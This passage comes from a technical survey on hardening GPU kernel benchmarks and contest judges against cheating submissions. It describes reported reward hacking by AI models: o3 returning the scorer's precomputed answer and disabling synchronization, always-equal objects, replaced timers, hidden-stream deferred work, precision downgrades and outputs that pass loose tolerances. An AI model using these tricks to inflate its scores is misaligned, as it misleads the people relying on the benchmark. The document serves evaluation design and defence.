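The fix gives each call its own pair of timing events, synchronizes the GPU after the call and checks the output before continuing. A candidate that leaves an output to be filled in later now fails this check. The old harness had code to recheck outputs, but an indentation mistake meant it checked only the last of the 15.

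The proposal estimated the extra cost at about 5 microseconds per call, or 75 for the batch. A reviewer, G-structure, ran the new harness on a kernel known to be honest and found the far larger increase mentioned earlier, from 23 to 266 microseconds. Most of the measured time is then the harness's own overhead. Suppose two kernels take 20 and 26 microseconds, a difference of 30%. If the harness adds 243 microseconds to each, the difference shrinks to about 2%, which noise could easily hide.

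G-structure also pointed out that an output being correct when it is checked doesn't prove that the calls were independent. If the candidate can read all 15 inputs from the start, it can solve them all in the first call and return the other answers later. The harness can prevent this by withholding each input until the previous call has ended.

As a cheaper alternative, G-structure suggested fingerprinting the outputs:

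1. After a randomly chosen call returns, the harness reads 256 to 1,024 elements of its output and combines them with random weights into a single number.
2. After the whole batch, it computes the same number again from the same memory.
3. If the number has changed, something wrote to the output after the call had returned.

With this check, the score was about 26.6 microseconds, 13.9% above the original. The check can also catch deferred work with only one or two probes. If a candidate waits until the last of 15 calls to do all the work, 14 outputs change late. One random probe has a 93% chance of landing on one of these, and two probes on different calls always include at least one.

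The fingerprint depends on the work running in the current stream. It cannot detect a batch that the candidate solved early, because nothing changes afterwards. It also misses a late write that puts the same numbers back. This can happen if the inputs repeat and the memory still holds the previous answers, so fresh inputs prevent it.

### Clocks and comparisons that candidates replace

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, gives examples of OpenAI's model o3 interfering with the code that scored it. In one case, the task was to write a fast kernel. The model's code found the correct answer that the scoring program had already computed, returned it, and disabled synchronization so that the scorer could not measure the real running time. In another case, the code returned an object that always counted as equal to whatever the scorer compared it with. The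 check for ordinary tensors would catch that object but not the disabled synchronization.

Later systems did similar things. Lin and colleagues rejected 134 submissions (3.3% of the total) for replacing timing functions to report shorter times. Zhong and colleagues collected 15 publicly reported ways to exploit KernelBench and classified 11 as attacks on the timing and correctness code and four as exploits of the tasks themselves.

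The harness can detect replaced functions by recording their memory addresses before it loads the candidate and checking them again after the run. Lin and colleagues do this for the critical timing functions. *KernelAudit* covers the CPU timer, the methods of GPU events and the synchronization function, and it caught both tampering programs in its tests. Two programs are weak evidence that it would catch other kinds of tampering. The audit found no timing violation in 716 records, but 44 of them lacked observations from its timing checks, and the failed stream test shows that the audit could have missed hidden work.

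Comparing functions before and after the run also misses a function that the candidate replaces during timing and then restores. The harness can reduce this risk if, before loading any submitted code, it saves its own references to the original functions and later calls those. These functions may depend on others that the candidate can change, so the list of things to protect can become long.

Compiled timing code removes many of them. PyGPUBench runs its main loop in C++ and calls the candidate from there. This lowers the overhead and keeps the benchmark's data away from Python's inspection tools, which let a program look through the variables of the code that called it. The library also requires users to import submitted code only inside a designated function, so it cannot run earlier. A candidate that contains its own compiled code can still reach its process's memory. Only a separate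 process, discussed two sections later, keeps the clock's code and data out of that memory.

### Differences that nobody intended

Even with an honest candidate and an intact clock, two programs may not run under the same conditions.

In the simplest case, the timer includes one-time setup during the first call. In an example from Jan's *How we (try to) benchmark GPU kernels accurately*, the first call to a batched matrix multiplication takes 2,775.5 microseconds and the second takes 22.4, because PyTorch loads the library's kernels when a program first needs them. If a harness averaged 100 calls without a warm-up, the first call would raise the mean to about 50 microseconds.

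Compiling the candidate can cause a less obvious delay. KernelBench-style harnesses often time the baseline, compile the submitted code and then time the candidate. Arellano's *Where Did My Microseconds Go?* traces an error in the test suite of his company, Wafer, to this sequence. Compilation took about 30 seconds, during which Linux moved the Python process to another CPU core. The new core's cache did not contain the data needed to launch kernels, so each launch took longer until the cache had filled.

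| Measurement | Time per call |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline, before compilation | 16.39 µs |
| Candidate after compilation, no warm-up | 23.64 µs |
| Candidate after ten warm-up calls | 18.45 µs |
| Candidate with the process fixed to one core, no warm-up | 18.89 µs |

Without a warm-up, the candidate appears 44% slower than the baseline, and with one it appears about 13% slower. Arellano writes that it is 12% faster in the steady state, but the figures in his post don't support that. Ten warm-up calls were enough in this test. Wafer nevertheless fixed the process to one core during compilation and raised its default from 500 warm-up calls to 5,000. For a kernel that takes 1 millisecond, the same 5-microsecond error would be only 0.5%.

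Input values can also change the speed, even when the number of operations stays the same. *ThunderKittens 2.0* (Sul and Ré, 2026) describes weeks of trying to match NVIDIA's CUTLASS matrix multiplication kernels, which appeared to be 100 to 150 trillion operations per second faster. CUTLASS's profiler was rounding the inputs to whole numbers. Such inputs cause fewer bits to flip in the GPU's circuits, which reduces power use and makes the GPU less likely to lower its clock speed. Choices like this one can shift benchmark results by up to 10%, so the baseline and the candidate should receive exactly the same inputs.

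Harness designers deal with the clock speed and the cache in different ways:

| Harness | Warm-up | Clock speed | L2 cache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lin and colleagues | 10 calls | Locked at 1,500 MHz on a B200 | Overwrites a 256 MB buffer before every timed call |
| Sul and Ré | 500 calls | Reaches a steady state during the warm-up; half a second of rest between kernels | Rotates through inputs so that each set pushes out the last |
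| *CANN Bench* | A heavy matrix multiplication and reduction | The warm-up drives the processor to its sustained peak | Clears it between timed runs |

Locking the GPU's clock makes runs comparable, but the fixed speed may be lower than the GPU would choose in practice. A long warm-up gives more realistic conditions, although the clock can still drift if the room or a neighbouring GPU gets hotter. *NVBench* lets users lock the clock and reports both CPU and GPU times for each run with a clean cache.

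Sul and Ré found that explicitly flushing the cache lengthened the measured times, even though the flush was outside the timed region. They instead prepare enough sets of inputs that their combined size exceeds three times that of the cache. A B200 has 128 megabytes of L2 cache, so if each set is 32 megabytes, their formula gives 13 sets.

Their method places two timing events around 100 back-to-back calls. This adds very little overhead, which suits honest kernels, but a candidate can exploit it by deferring work, as in the GPU MODE case. G-structure addresses this conflict by leaving the high-overhead checks out of most runs and applying them only in separate integrity repeats. This works only if the candidate cannot predict which runs the harness will check.

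CUDA-L1 relies more on repetition. It gives each evaluation its own GPU and runs the reference and the candidate in random order for 30 minutes. It then splits the results into seven groups, discards the evaluation if the groups differ too much, and takes the median of the group averages. If a speedup exceeds 3x or is more than twice the previous best, it repeats the measurement on another GPU and accepts the speedup only if the two results differ by less than 10%. These precautions remove random errors, but they would not have exposed the hidden streams, because a second GPU would reproduce the same false speedup.

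A harness can measure its own noise by timing the reference against itself, which should give a speedup of 1. *KernelAudit* runs this test and reports a candidate's speedup only if the result is stable and close to 1. Of 577 records, 394 failed the test. The team used a shared machine with unlocked clocks, so the failure rate may be lower elsewhere. Still, a published speedup of 1.05x means little if the same harness can report a 5% difference between two copies of one program.

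### Times that no hardware could reach

A harness can also reject a time without knowing how the candidate produced it. The speed-of-light bound is the shortest time in which the hardware could do the task:

T_SOL = max(operations / peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved / memory bandwidth)

The formula takes the larger of the two values because a GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, but it cannot finish before both are complete.

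The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works through an example for KernelBench with two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an H100 GPU. The matrices are in BF16, which uses two bytes per number.

1. Multiplying them takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion.
2. The H100 can perform about 990 trillion such operations per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
3. Reading both matrices once and writing the result moves about 100 million bytes. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this takes about 0.03 milliseconds.
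4. The bound is the larger value, 0.138 milliseconds.

A time below the bound means something is wrong. The lab adds that a time very close to the bound is also worth checking, since the calculation assumes perfect use of the hardware and no launch overhead. The bound limits the speedup too, so if the baseline takes 0.2 milliseconds, no candidate can be more than 1.45x faster.

Lin and colleagues build this idea into their score. Let T_b be the time of a fixed baseline and T_k the candidate's time:

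S = 1 / (1 + (T_k − T_SOL) / (T_b − T_SOL))

With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a bound of 50, a candidate that takes 100 scores 0.5 and one that takes 50 scores 1. A false time of 25 microseconds would score 2, and a time of zero would score infinity, so the harness can't put impossible times into the formula. When Lin and colleagues see such a time, they inspect the candidate for reward hacking and review the bound itself. According to a survey of related systems in *CompoundingKernel* (2026), one project by Cursor and NVIDIA protected against cheating by relying on the benchmark to invalidate such results.

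The bound needs reviewing because an honest candidate can beat a bound that is wrong. The tool that Lin and colleagues use counts the reference program's operations from the shapes of its tensors, not their values. If the reference used a full matrix multiplication to multiply by a diagonal matrix, the bound for the sizes in the example above would again be 0.138 milliseconds. But a kernel that only scales each row has to move about 67 million bytes, which takes 0.02 milliseconds, so it could honestly run almost seven times faster than the bound.

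Other assumptions can fail in the same way. If the data is still in the L2 cache, the kernel can read it faster than the main memory's bandwidth allows. If the clock is not locked, the GPU may run faster than the frequency used in the calculation. A candidate that computes in lower precision has a higher peak rate, and whether that is acceptable depends on the task's rules. In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues found that physically impossible scores had passed the verifier in open kernel competitions, and added deliberately conservative limits.

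This test misses false times that are above the bound. Suppose a matrix multiplication takes 0.2 milliseconds when timed correctly, and a candidate runs a quarter of that work on another stream, where the timer misses it. The harness records 0.15 milliseconds, which is possible for an H100. In general, if a correctly timed kernel takes n times as long as the bound, a candidate can show a false speedup of up to n and still pass. Lin and colleagues observed that a kernel can be ten times faster than PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the bound, so a further tenfold false speedup would pass the test.

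The test also fails when only the baseline's time is wrong. The candidate that made the reference do extra work got its entire speedup of 93,862 from the slower baseline. To catch this, the harness has to compare the baseline's time with one it measured before loading any submitted code. CANN Bench avoids the problem by storing a baseline time with every test case, but its maintainers have to update those times when the hardware or software changes.

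## Reduced precision and how close is close enough

A candidate can also run faster by calculating less precisely. The timing is still correct because the work happens inside the timed region, so the harness has to determine from the output whether a difference from the expected result is ordinary rounding, an acceptable loss of precision or a wrong answer.

### Four number formats

A floating-point number consists of a sign bit, exponent bits, which determine its range, and mantissa bits, which determine its precision. GPU code mostly uses four formats:

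| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest rounding error, relative to the number | Largest number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FP32 (single precision) | 8 | 23 | 0.00000006 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| TF32 | 8 | 10 | 0.0005 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.0005 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.004 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

TF32 is a way of multiplying matrices, not a storage format. The GPU reads FP32 inputs, rounds them to TF32, multiplies them exactly, adds the products in FP32 and writes an FP32 result (Stosic, *Training Neural Networks with Tensor Cores*). A harness therefore cannot tell from the output's type whether a candidate used TF32. Because of the rounding to TF32, even multiplying a matrix by the identity matrix may change it, as PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) warns. For example, an entry of 1.0001 becomes 1.

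Lower precision can save a lot of time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, put the speedup from TF32 at up to eight times for large matrix multiplications. NVIDIA's *TensorFloat-32 in the A100 GPU Accelerates AI Training, HPC up to 20x* adds that FP16 and BF16 run at twice the rate of TF32 on the A100.

### When the right answer is smaller than the tolerance

The tolerance test accepts a candidate value c for a reference value r if |c − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|. It needs the absolute term, atol, because the relative term is zero when r is zero. But if all the correct values are much smaller than atol, the test accepts almost any values of similar size, as well as zeros, as in the tasks METR removed.

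Softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, often produces such values. With 16,384 classes, a typical value is 1/16,384, or about 0.00006. If atol and rtol are both 0.001, the test accepts anything from slightly below zero to about 0.00106, including zero itself and a value 17 times the correct one.

Wafer's *Case Study* (2026) describes a kernel that passed this way with a claimed speedup of 104.89x, the same kernel mentioned earlier that overran its shared memory. Its task was to multiply a 128 × 16,384 matrix by a 16,384 × 16,384 one and apply softmax, and it returned near-uniform garbage in 0.020 milliseconds. The multiplication alone takes 2 × 128 × 16,384², or about 68.7 billion, operations. Doing them in that time would require 3.4 quadrillion operations per second, about 21 times the FP32 peak of AMD's MI300X, so a speed-of-light bound would have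 rejected the result. (Wafer puts the ratio at roughly 1,000, which is an arithmetic error.)

In September 2026, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, looked for KernelBench tasks with this weakness. The benchmark's code now sets both tolerances to 0.0001 for FP32 and 0.01 for FP16 and BF16. Of the first 60 single-operation tasks, a tensor of zeros passes four at the looser setting and two at the stricter one:

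| Task | Largest correct value | Zeros pass at 0.0001 | Zeros pass at 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius norm | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | No | Yes |
| L2 norm | 0.0068 | No | Yes |

Two of the generated kernels exploited the softmax task, whose rows have 393,216 elements. One kernel applied softmax to chunks of 1,024 elements instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. Its values were about 0.001 instead of 0.0000025, an error well within the tolerance of 0.01. For two days, Agarwal and colleagues treated its 1.741x speedup as their best result. The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and scored a 283x speedup, which made them suspicious because no GPU could move the data that fast. The model produced both kernels even though nobody had trained it to raise this score.

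KernelBench's maintainers enlarged tasks in version 0.1 to get more reliable timings, but this can make the problem worse, because a longer softmax row has smaller values. A designer can find weak tasks before releasing a benchmark by comparing the largest correct output with the tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues did this for their own 12 tasks and found one whose largest output was only 1.25 times the tolerance. After they changed how the tasks generate data, the smallest ratio was 38.9.

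Lin and colleagues' harness rejects an all-zero output when the reference's output is nontrivial. A candidate that returns 0.000001 everywhere is just as wrong, but it would pass this check.

### Bugs that a fixed test accepts

A loose tolerance can also hide unintentional bugs. To study this, Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, built 24 kernels. Fifteen are correct, and nine contain a planted bug of a kind that language models introduce when writing kernels, such as a missing square root or a wrong constant. Sarkar then compared two ways of testing them.

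One test is a conventional tolerance check on inputs of a single shape. The other test draws shapes at random from a list that includes awkward sizes such as 3, 7 and 1,025, and runs each kernel in FP32 and FP16. It compares the outputs with a reference that computes in FP64 (double precision) and then rounds to the kernel's own format. Each operation and format has its own absolute tolerance. With 30 trials for each combination, there were about 1,440 cases.

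The fixed-shape test accepted all nine buggy kernels. The varied test rejected all nine and accepted all 15 correct ones. Sarkar later added a correct and a buggy version of another operation and got the same verdicts on five types of GPU.

One of the planted bugs shows how shape and tolerance interact. A softmax kernel processes each row in a block with more slots than the row has elements, and it should fill the unused slots with minus infinity so that they contribute nothing to the sum. The buggy kernel fills them with zeros, and each zero adds e⁰ = 1. Suppose every score in the row is zero:

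- A row of 256 fits a block of 256 exactly, so the output is right.
- A row of 3 in a block of 4 gives 1/4 instead of 1/3, an error of 0.083 that most tests would catch.
- A row of 1,025 in a block of 2,048 gives 0.00049 instead of 0.00098. Each value is only half what it should be, but the error is 0.00049, and a test with an atol of 0.001 accepts it.

In Sarkar's tests, this kernel failed 13 of 30 randomly chosen cases, 6 of 10 when all the sizes were awkward, and none of 10 when all were regular.

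The claim that a fixed-shape test misses all nine bugs is harder to accept. One buggy kernel omits the factor of 0.5 in GELU, a common activation function, so it doubles every output. For an input of 1, it returns 1.683 instead of 0.841. KernelBench's original tolerance allows an error of 0.018 for that output, so KernelBench would reject the kernel at any shape. Sarkar says the test misses the bug because its tolerance is larger than the error, but that tolerance would have to be far looser than KernelBench's.

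The missing square root is a more convincing case. RMSNorm divides a vector by the square root of its mean square, but the buggy kernel divides by the mean square itself. Standard random inputs have a mean square close to 1. If it is 1.01, the correct divisor is about 1.005 and the kernel's output is 0.5% too small, so it passes with an rtol of 0.01.

Sarkar planted the bugs by hand, so the results don't measure how often real generated kernels contain them. Detecting all nine is also weak evidence that other kinds of bugs would be detected.

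### Computing in FP16 and converting back

If a task supplies FP32 inputs and expects an FP32 output, a candidate can convert the inputs to FP16, do the calculation faster in that format and convert the result back. Lin and colleagues call this a precision downgrade. It was the most common exploit in their tests, with 259 submissions (6.4% of the total).

Whether a tolerance can detect the downgrade depends on the calculation. The table compares a candidate that keeps its running total in FP32 with one that rounds the total to FP16 after every addition. Both tolerances are 0.01.

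| Numbers to add, in order | FP32 total | FP16 total | Allowed error | FP16 result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 ones | 4,096 | 2,048 | 40.97 | Fails |
| Sixteen times 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5977 | 0.026 | Passes |
| 1,024 ones | 1,024 | 1,024 | 10.25 | Passes |

The sum of 4,096 ones gets stuck at 2,048 because FP16 has only 11 significant bits, including the implicit leading bit, so above 2,048 it can represent only even numbers. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,049, which rounds back to 2,048, and every later addition does the same. The tolerance easily separates the two candidates.

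The sum of sixteen 0.1s is off by 0.0023, which passes under the original KernelBench tolerance but fails under the newer one for FP32. For 1,024 ones, both candidates return exactly the right total, so no tolerance can distinguish them.

The order of addition also matters. If a candidate adds the 4,096 ones in pairs, then repeatedly adds the resulting sums in pairs, every FP16 total is a power of two and the answer is exact. This method is a tree reduction, and GPUs often use it. *More In-Depth Details of Floating Point Precision*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, notes that tree reductions are typically much more accurate than adding numbers one after another. A tolerance test therefore measures rounding error, not which format the candidate used.

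The harness can check the output for signs that it was converted from FP16 to FP32. An FP16 number converted to FP32 has zeros in its last 13 mantissa bits, so an output in which every number has those zeros is suspicious if the reference's output doesn't show the same pattern. A candidate can avoid this test by doing its last step in FP32.

FP16 also has a smaller range. Multiplying 300 by 300 gives 90,000, which is above FP16's limit and becomes infinity. A test that uses only inputs between 0 and 1 will seldom reveal this.

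Lower precision isn't wrong in itself. PyTorch's developers recommend TF32 for matrix multiplication if a network doesn't need full FP32 precision, and say most neural networks train as well with TF32 as with FP32. Lin and colleagues permit conversion to a lower precision if the input and output types match and the result meets a tight tolerance, because some problems don't need all 32 bits.

Some methods use low precision in a controlled way. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) computes every component in low precision and then recomputes only those that need more. If ρ is the share it recomputes, the total cost is:

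c_mixed = c_low + ρ × c_high

Suppose the low-precision calculation takes half as much compute as the high-precision one. Recomputing 20% of the components in high precision brings the total to 70% of the compute for a full high-precision calculation, while recomputing 60% brings it to 110%. A harness that rejects every conversion to a lower-precision format would reject this method even when it produces accurate results.

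### A baseline in the same precision

A difference in precision can distort a speedup even if the harness accepts both results as correct. By default, PyTorch disables TF32 for matrix multiplication but enables it for convolutions, so KernelBench's baseline multiplied matrices in full FP32. A candidate could call NVIDIA's matrix library with TF32 enabled and appear much faster without any new kernel.

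The correctness test cannot stop this when all the inputs are positive, as they are in many KernelBench tasks. Rounding to TF32 changes each input by at most 1/2,048 of its value, so it changes each product by at most slightly less than 0.001 of its value. A sum of positive products therefore also has a relative error below 0.001. Zhang and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.001, so this rounding cannot cause a failure by itself.

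When inputs have both signs, large products cancel and leave some correct results near zero, but the rounding errors don't shrink with them. If each result is the sum of 4,096 products of standard normal numbers, the typical TF32 error is roughly 0.02, while the test allows only about 0.001 for results near zero. The same tolerance therefore does separate TF32 from FP32, and a legitimate TF32 baseline would fail the test.

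Zhang and colleagues reran KernelBench after switching on TF32 for the PyTorch baseline and adding hidden tests with rescaled and sign-flipped inputs. The average speedup of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43x to 0.88x, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

They report the fall separately for each KernelBench level. Level 1 has 100 single operations, level 2 has 100 chains of operations, and level 3 has 50 whole models.

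| GPT-5.5's average speedup | Original protocol | After one change | After both changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level 1 | 1.37x | 1.17x (hidden tests) | 0.90x |
| Level 2 | 1.67x | 0.88x (TF32 baseline) | 0.85x |

At level 2, the baseline change accounts for nearly all of the fall in average speedup. At level 1, the hidden tests cut the average speedup by 15%, and the baseline change cut what was left by 23%. On 53 of the 250 tasks, the baseline change alone cut at least one model's speedup by half or more. The hidden tests alone rejected a previously accepted kernel on 29 tasks, and both changes had an effect on another six.

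Most of the inflated speedup at level 2 therefore came from comparing different precisions, not from wrong answers. If the task allows TF32, enabling it for the baseline is a reasonable correction, but it puts a candidate that stays in full FP32 at a disadvantage because that candidate computes more precisely than the baseline. If the task requires FP32, the designer should keep the baseline in FP32 and reject candidates that use TF32.

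As a check, Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment in BF16, where PyTorch uses the GPU's fast matrix units (Tensor Cores) by default. GPT-5.5's average speedup at level 2 was 1.63x. They take this as confirmation that the low FP32 results come from the baseline, but the comparison doesn't isolate the baseline's effect. They also report that multiplication takes about half as long in BF16, so combining the remaining steps into one kernel saves a larger share of the time. And GPT-5.5 solved only 84.5% of the level 2 tasks in BF16, compared with 99% in FP32, so the averages cover different tasks. The result does show that the model can beat a baseline that uses Tensor Cores.

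The tolerance can change an average speedup. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, the share of level 1 tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90x to 1.25x. Claude Opus 4.7's rose from 0.46x to 0.85x. The averages rose without any kernel becoming faster, because the stricter test removed tasks that add up very many numbers, where rounding errors are largest and the models' kernels were mostly slow. KernelBench's fast_p score avoids this because it counts every task, including those the candidate fails.

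### Setting the tolerance from measurements

An FP32 reference has its own rounding errors, so a candidate that disagrees with it may be more accurate. A harness can check this by rerunning the reference in FP64 and comparing both results with the FP64 output.

PyTorch's benchmark suite compares the candidate's error with three times the reference's own error. One model failed because its result differed from the FP64 answer by 0.00144, four times the reference's error of 0.00036. *Allow higher fp16 tolerance for phlippe_resnet on CUDA 12.8*, a change to the suite, raised the tolerance for that model, which had needed it only since an update to NVIDIA's software. Even a rule that adapts to each task may need exceptions when the software changes.

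Li and colleagues use the FP64 result to set the tolerance in *KernelAudit*:

1. They run the reference in FP32 and FP64 on the same input and measure the difference for every element.
2. They take the 99th percentile of the absolute differences and of the relative ones, and multiply each by four.
3. They use these as atol and rtol, with minimums of 0.00000001 and 0.00001.
4. If the calculated rtol is above 0.001, they give no verdict, because the reference is too imprecise to judge the candidate.

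For example, if the relative difference at the 99th percentile is 0.00002, rtol is 0.00008. A candidate that rounds its output to FP16 can be off by 0.0005 times each value, so it would almost certainly fail. For Wafer's softmax, an atol set this way would also be far below the correct values. The fourth step matters because raising the tolerance until the reference passes could let almost anything else pass.

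Lin and colleagues run the reference repeatedly on random inputs, find the absolute tolerance it needs and multiply that tolerance by 1.25. For each workload, they store the tolerance and the share of elements that must match. That share needs to be chosen carefully, because a 99% requirement would let a candidate pass with 163 of 16,384 elements completely wrong.

Tolerances can also come from kernels already known to be correct. Sarkar's *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels* (2026) records the largest error in each passing run of such a kernel, takes the 95th percentile and multiplies it by 1.5. For attention in FP16, this gave a tolerance 2,184 times tighter than the one chosen by hand. On seven buggy kernels with a correct counterpart, the share of cases the test caught rose from 73.2% to 82.4%. False alarms rose from none to 20 in 1,882 cases.

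Most of the gain came from softmax bugs like the one above. For the GELU kernel in FP16, the tighter tolerance caught nothing new, since the old one already caught 96% of the cases. The measurements come from a single type of GPU, and other hardware can round differently. According to PyTorch, AMD's MI300 rounds down when it adds TF32 products. The resulting errors are two to three times as large as NVIDIA's, so a tolerance calibrated on NVIDIA hardware could reject a legitimate kernel on AMD's.

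A designer can also calculate how the error should grow with problem size. If the rounding errors in a sum of N numbers are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical relative error is about u × √N, where u is the largest error of one rounding. In FP32, u is 0.00000006, so a sum of 100 numbers has an error of about 0.0000006 and a sum of a million about 0.00006. A fixed tolerance that suits the longer sum is a hundred times too loose for the shorter one. Zhang and colleagues used a similar calculation, which allowed for several operations in a row, to choose a tolerance of 0.001, but they applied it to every FP32 task.

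### Checks that don't compare single elements

The softmax failures are easier to catch with an error measured relative to the whole output. Agarwal and colleagues divide the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the error tensor by that of the reference tensor, and require a result below 0.02. An output of all zeros gives exactly 1, however small the correct values are.

This test can miss a few bad elements in a large tensor. If 10,000 correct values are all 1 and the candidate returns 0 for one of them and 1 for the rest, the result is only 0.01. A second test therefore divides the largest single error by the largest correct value and requires a result below 0.05. The candidate fails this test with a result of 1. These limits suit BF16, but an FP32 task would need much stricter ones.

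Mathematical identities provide another check that doesn't depend on the size of the values. Softmax rows must add up to 1, and a normalized vector must have length 1. Suppose a softmax over 16,384 classes has correct values between 0.00003 and 0.0001:

| Candidate's output | Each element, with atol and rtol of 0.001 | Relative error of the whole output below 0.02 | Rows add up to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
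| All zeros | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The correct values, doubled | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 1/16,384 everywhere | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The correct values in random order | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The identity alone would accept two of these wrong answers, so it can only supplement a comparison with the reference.

Agarwal and colleagues also check how much of the output the candidate wrote. They say any one of their three kinds of correctness check detects both softmax kernels they found. That seems too strong, because the kernel that worked in chunks apparently filled its whole output and would pass the check on how much was written.

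### Writing the precision into the task

A tolerance cannot determine which precision a candidate may use, so the task description has to specify it. *KernelQuest*, a benchmark from the AI company Turing, prohibits TF32 and conversion to lower precision on FP32 tasks, and entrants learn this in advance. Lin and colleagues' rule is more permissive toward a candidate that finds a safe way to use fewer bits.

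A specification that asks for "the same precision as the reference" is not specific enough. By default, PyTorch lets some GPUs round intermediate sums to BF16 when multiplying BF16 matrices, but an entrant who reads the reference's code would see only the tensors' type. The specification should therefore state the formats used for inputs and outputs, for multiplication and for addition. The designer should then set PyTorch's options to match, for both the reference and the baseline.

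An output test alone cannot enforce such a rule, as the example of 1,024 ones shows. The harness can include inputs chosen to expose low precision, such as 4,096 ones, but a candidate that sums them in pairs would still pass, so a person or program also has to inspect the code. In *KernelAudit*, Li and colleagues record conversions to lower precision in the source but never reject a candidate on that evidence alone, since a conversion may affect only a step where the task allows lower precision.

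## Isolation, from contest judges to GPU benchmarks

A candidate that runs in the same process as the harness can access the harness's clock, its comparison code and sometimes the correct answers. Programming contests faced this problem long before GPU benchmarks did, because they run code from entrants who may want to cheat. They usually run each submission in a sandbox, which limits what the program can access and how much time and memory it can use.

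### How a contest judge runs a submission

A common choice is Isolate, a sandbox for Linux. Mareš and Blackham (2012), in *A New Contest Sandbox*, explain its design, and the current manual, ucw.cz's *isolate*, gives the commands. A judge can handle each test like this:

1. The judge creates an empty sandbox. If the sandbox already exists, Isolate resets it.
2. The judge copies the compiled program and one test input into the sandbox's working directory.
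3. Isolate starts the program as a new process under a user account with few privileges. The program reads its input from a file or a pipe and writes its output the same way.
4. When the program ends or exceeds a limit, Isolate reports its running time, memory use and exit status.
5. The judge collects the output, compares it with the correct answer and deletes the sandbox.

The submitted program never needs the correct answer, so the judge can keep that answer outside the sandbox. Forišek's 2006 paper *Security of Programming Contest Systems* recommends keeping most secret material off the machine while a submission compiles and runs.

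Isolate relies on two Linux kernel features, namespaces and control groups. Namespaces give a process its own view of the system, so the submitted program cannot see or signal processes outside the sandbox, has no network connection, and finds only the directories the judge chose, most of them read-only. Control groups measure and limit the resources that a whole group of processes uses together.

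The sandbox measures both CPU time and wall-clock time. CPU time counts only while a processor is running the program, and it is normally the main limit. Wall-clock time runs from start to exit, so a limit on it stops a program that sleeps forever. With control groups on, CPU time is summed over all processes, so a program can't get around the CPU limit by splitting its work among several.

CPU time measured outside the submitted code can still be wrong. Forišek describes Linux versions that checked which process was running only at each tick of the system clock. A program that always slept through the ticks could use a lot of CPU time without Linux recording it. Mareš (2021) explains in *Security of Grading Systems* that Linux fixed this in 2007 by reading the clock whenever it switches between processes.

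Older sandboxes stopped a program at every system call (a request to the operating system) and inspected the call. In Mareš and Blackham's test, a program that made a million system calls took 3.56 seconds both on its own and in Isolate, but 9.26 seconds in such a sandbox. Inspection is also unsafe when a program has several threads, because one thread can ask to open a harmless file and another can change the filename in the request after the sandbox has approved it. Namespaces avoid this race because the forbidden file does not exist inside the sandbox under any name. A GPU harness has the same race when it checks an output that another stream can still change.

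### Which leftover state the sandbox removes

When a process ends, Linux discards its memory, including any stored answers and replaced functions. When the first process in a process namespace ends, Linux also stops every other process in the namespace, so none keeps running during the next test. Deleting the working directory removes any files left there.

Forišek describes submissions that save precomputed results in a temporary file and read them in later runs, much as the cached eigensolver used its dictionary. Isolate prevents this only if the judge resets the sandbox between tests. If the judge runs several tests in one sandbox with control groups enabled, the reported memory use also includes data cached during earlier runs.

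Programs that aren't trying to cheat also leave files behind. SoSy-Lab (2019), a research group at LMU Munich, gives examples from tools that check software for errors. Some write temporary files with fixed names, so two runs at the same time collide. Others keep settings in the user's home directory, which makes results hard to reproduce. One tool's start script cleaned up by stopping every copy of three other programs on the machine, including any that belonged to a parallel run.

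*Reliable Benchmarking Requirements and Solutions* presents the group's own benchmarking tool, BenchExec, and argues that on Linux only control groups and namespaces can currently meet the requirements for reliable measurement. Wendler (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking*, still includes isolation of each run's communication and files in the checklist, along with accurate measurement of time and memory.

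A sandbox does not reset the hardware. The ucw.cz manual therefore recommends fixing the CPU frequency, running each evaluation on a single processor core and keeping other work off the machine. It also recommends turning off swapping, which moves data from memory to disk, because Isolate's memory limits don't cover swapped-out data. The technical checklist of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for secondary-school students, gives the same advice.

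### Contest graders that shared a process

The IOI itself has run submitted code and grading code in one process. Since 2010, its contestants have written functions instead of complete programs, and the organizers link these functions with a small grader that calls them. This spares contestants from handling input and output, and a function call is much faster than a message between processes.

Mareš illustrates the risk with a guessing game. The grader picks a secret number up to a million, and the submitted function has to find it in at most 20 questions. The grader keeps the secret number and the question count in memory that the submitted code can read and change.

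Organizers gave the grader's variables cryptic names, disguised its input file and made the grader write a secret marker at the start of its output. Some contestants still managed to cheat. Mareš calls a shared process "a very poor security boundary" and considers attempts to repair it futile. For example, organizers can link the grader to the standard library before adding the submission, so that the submission can't substitute its own library functions. But the submission can still restore the grader's memory to an earlier state, which also resets the count of questions.

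Mareš recommends checking the output outside the sandbox after the program has stopped. If a task is interactive, the program can exchange messages with a grader in another process. If messages are too slow, the two processes can share memory, and the grader should copy the data before checking it.

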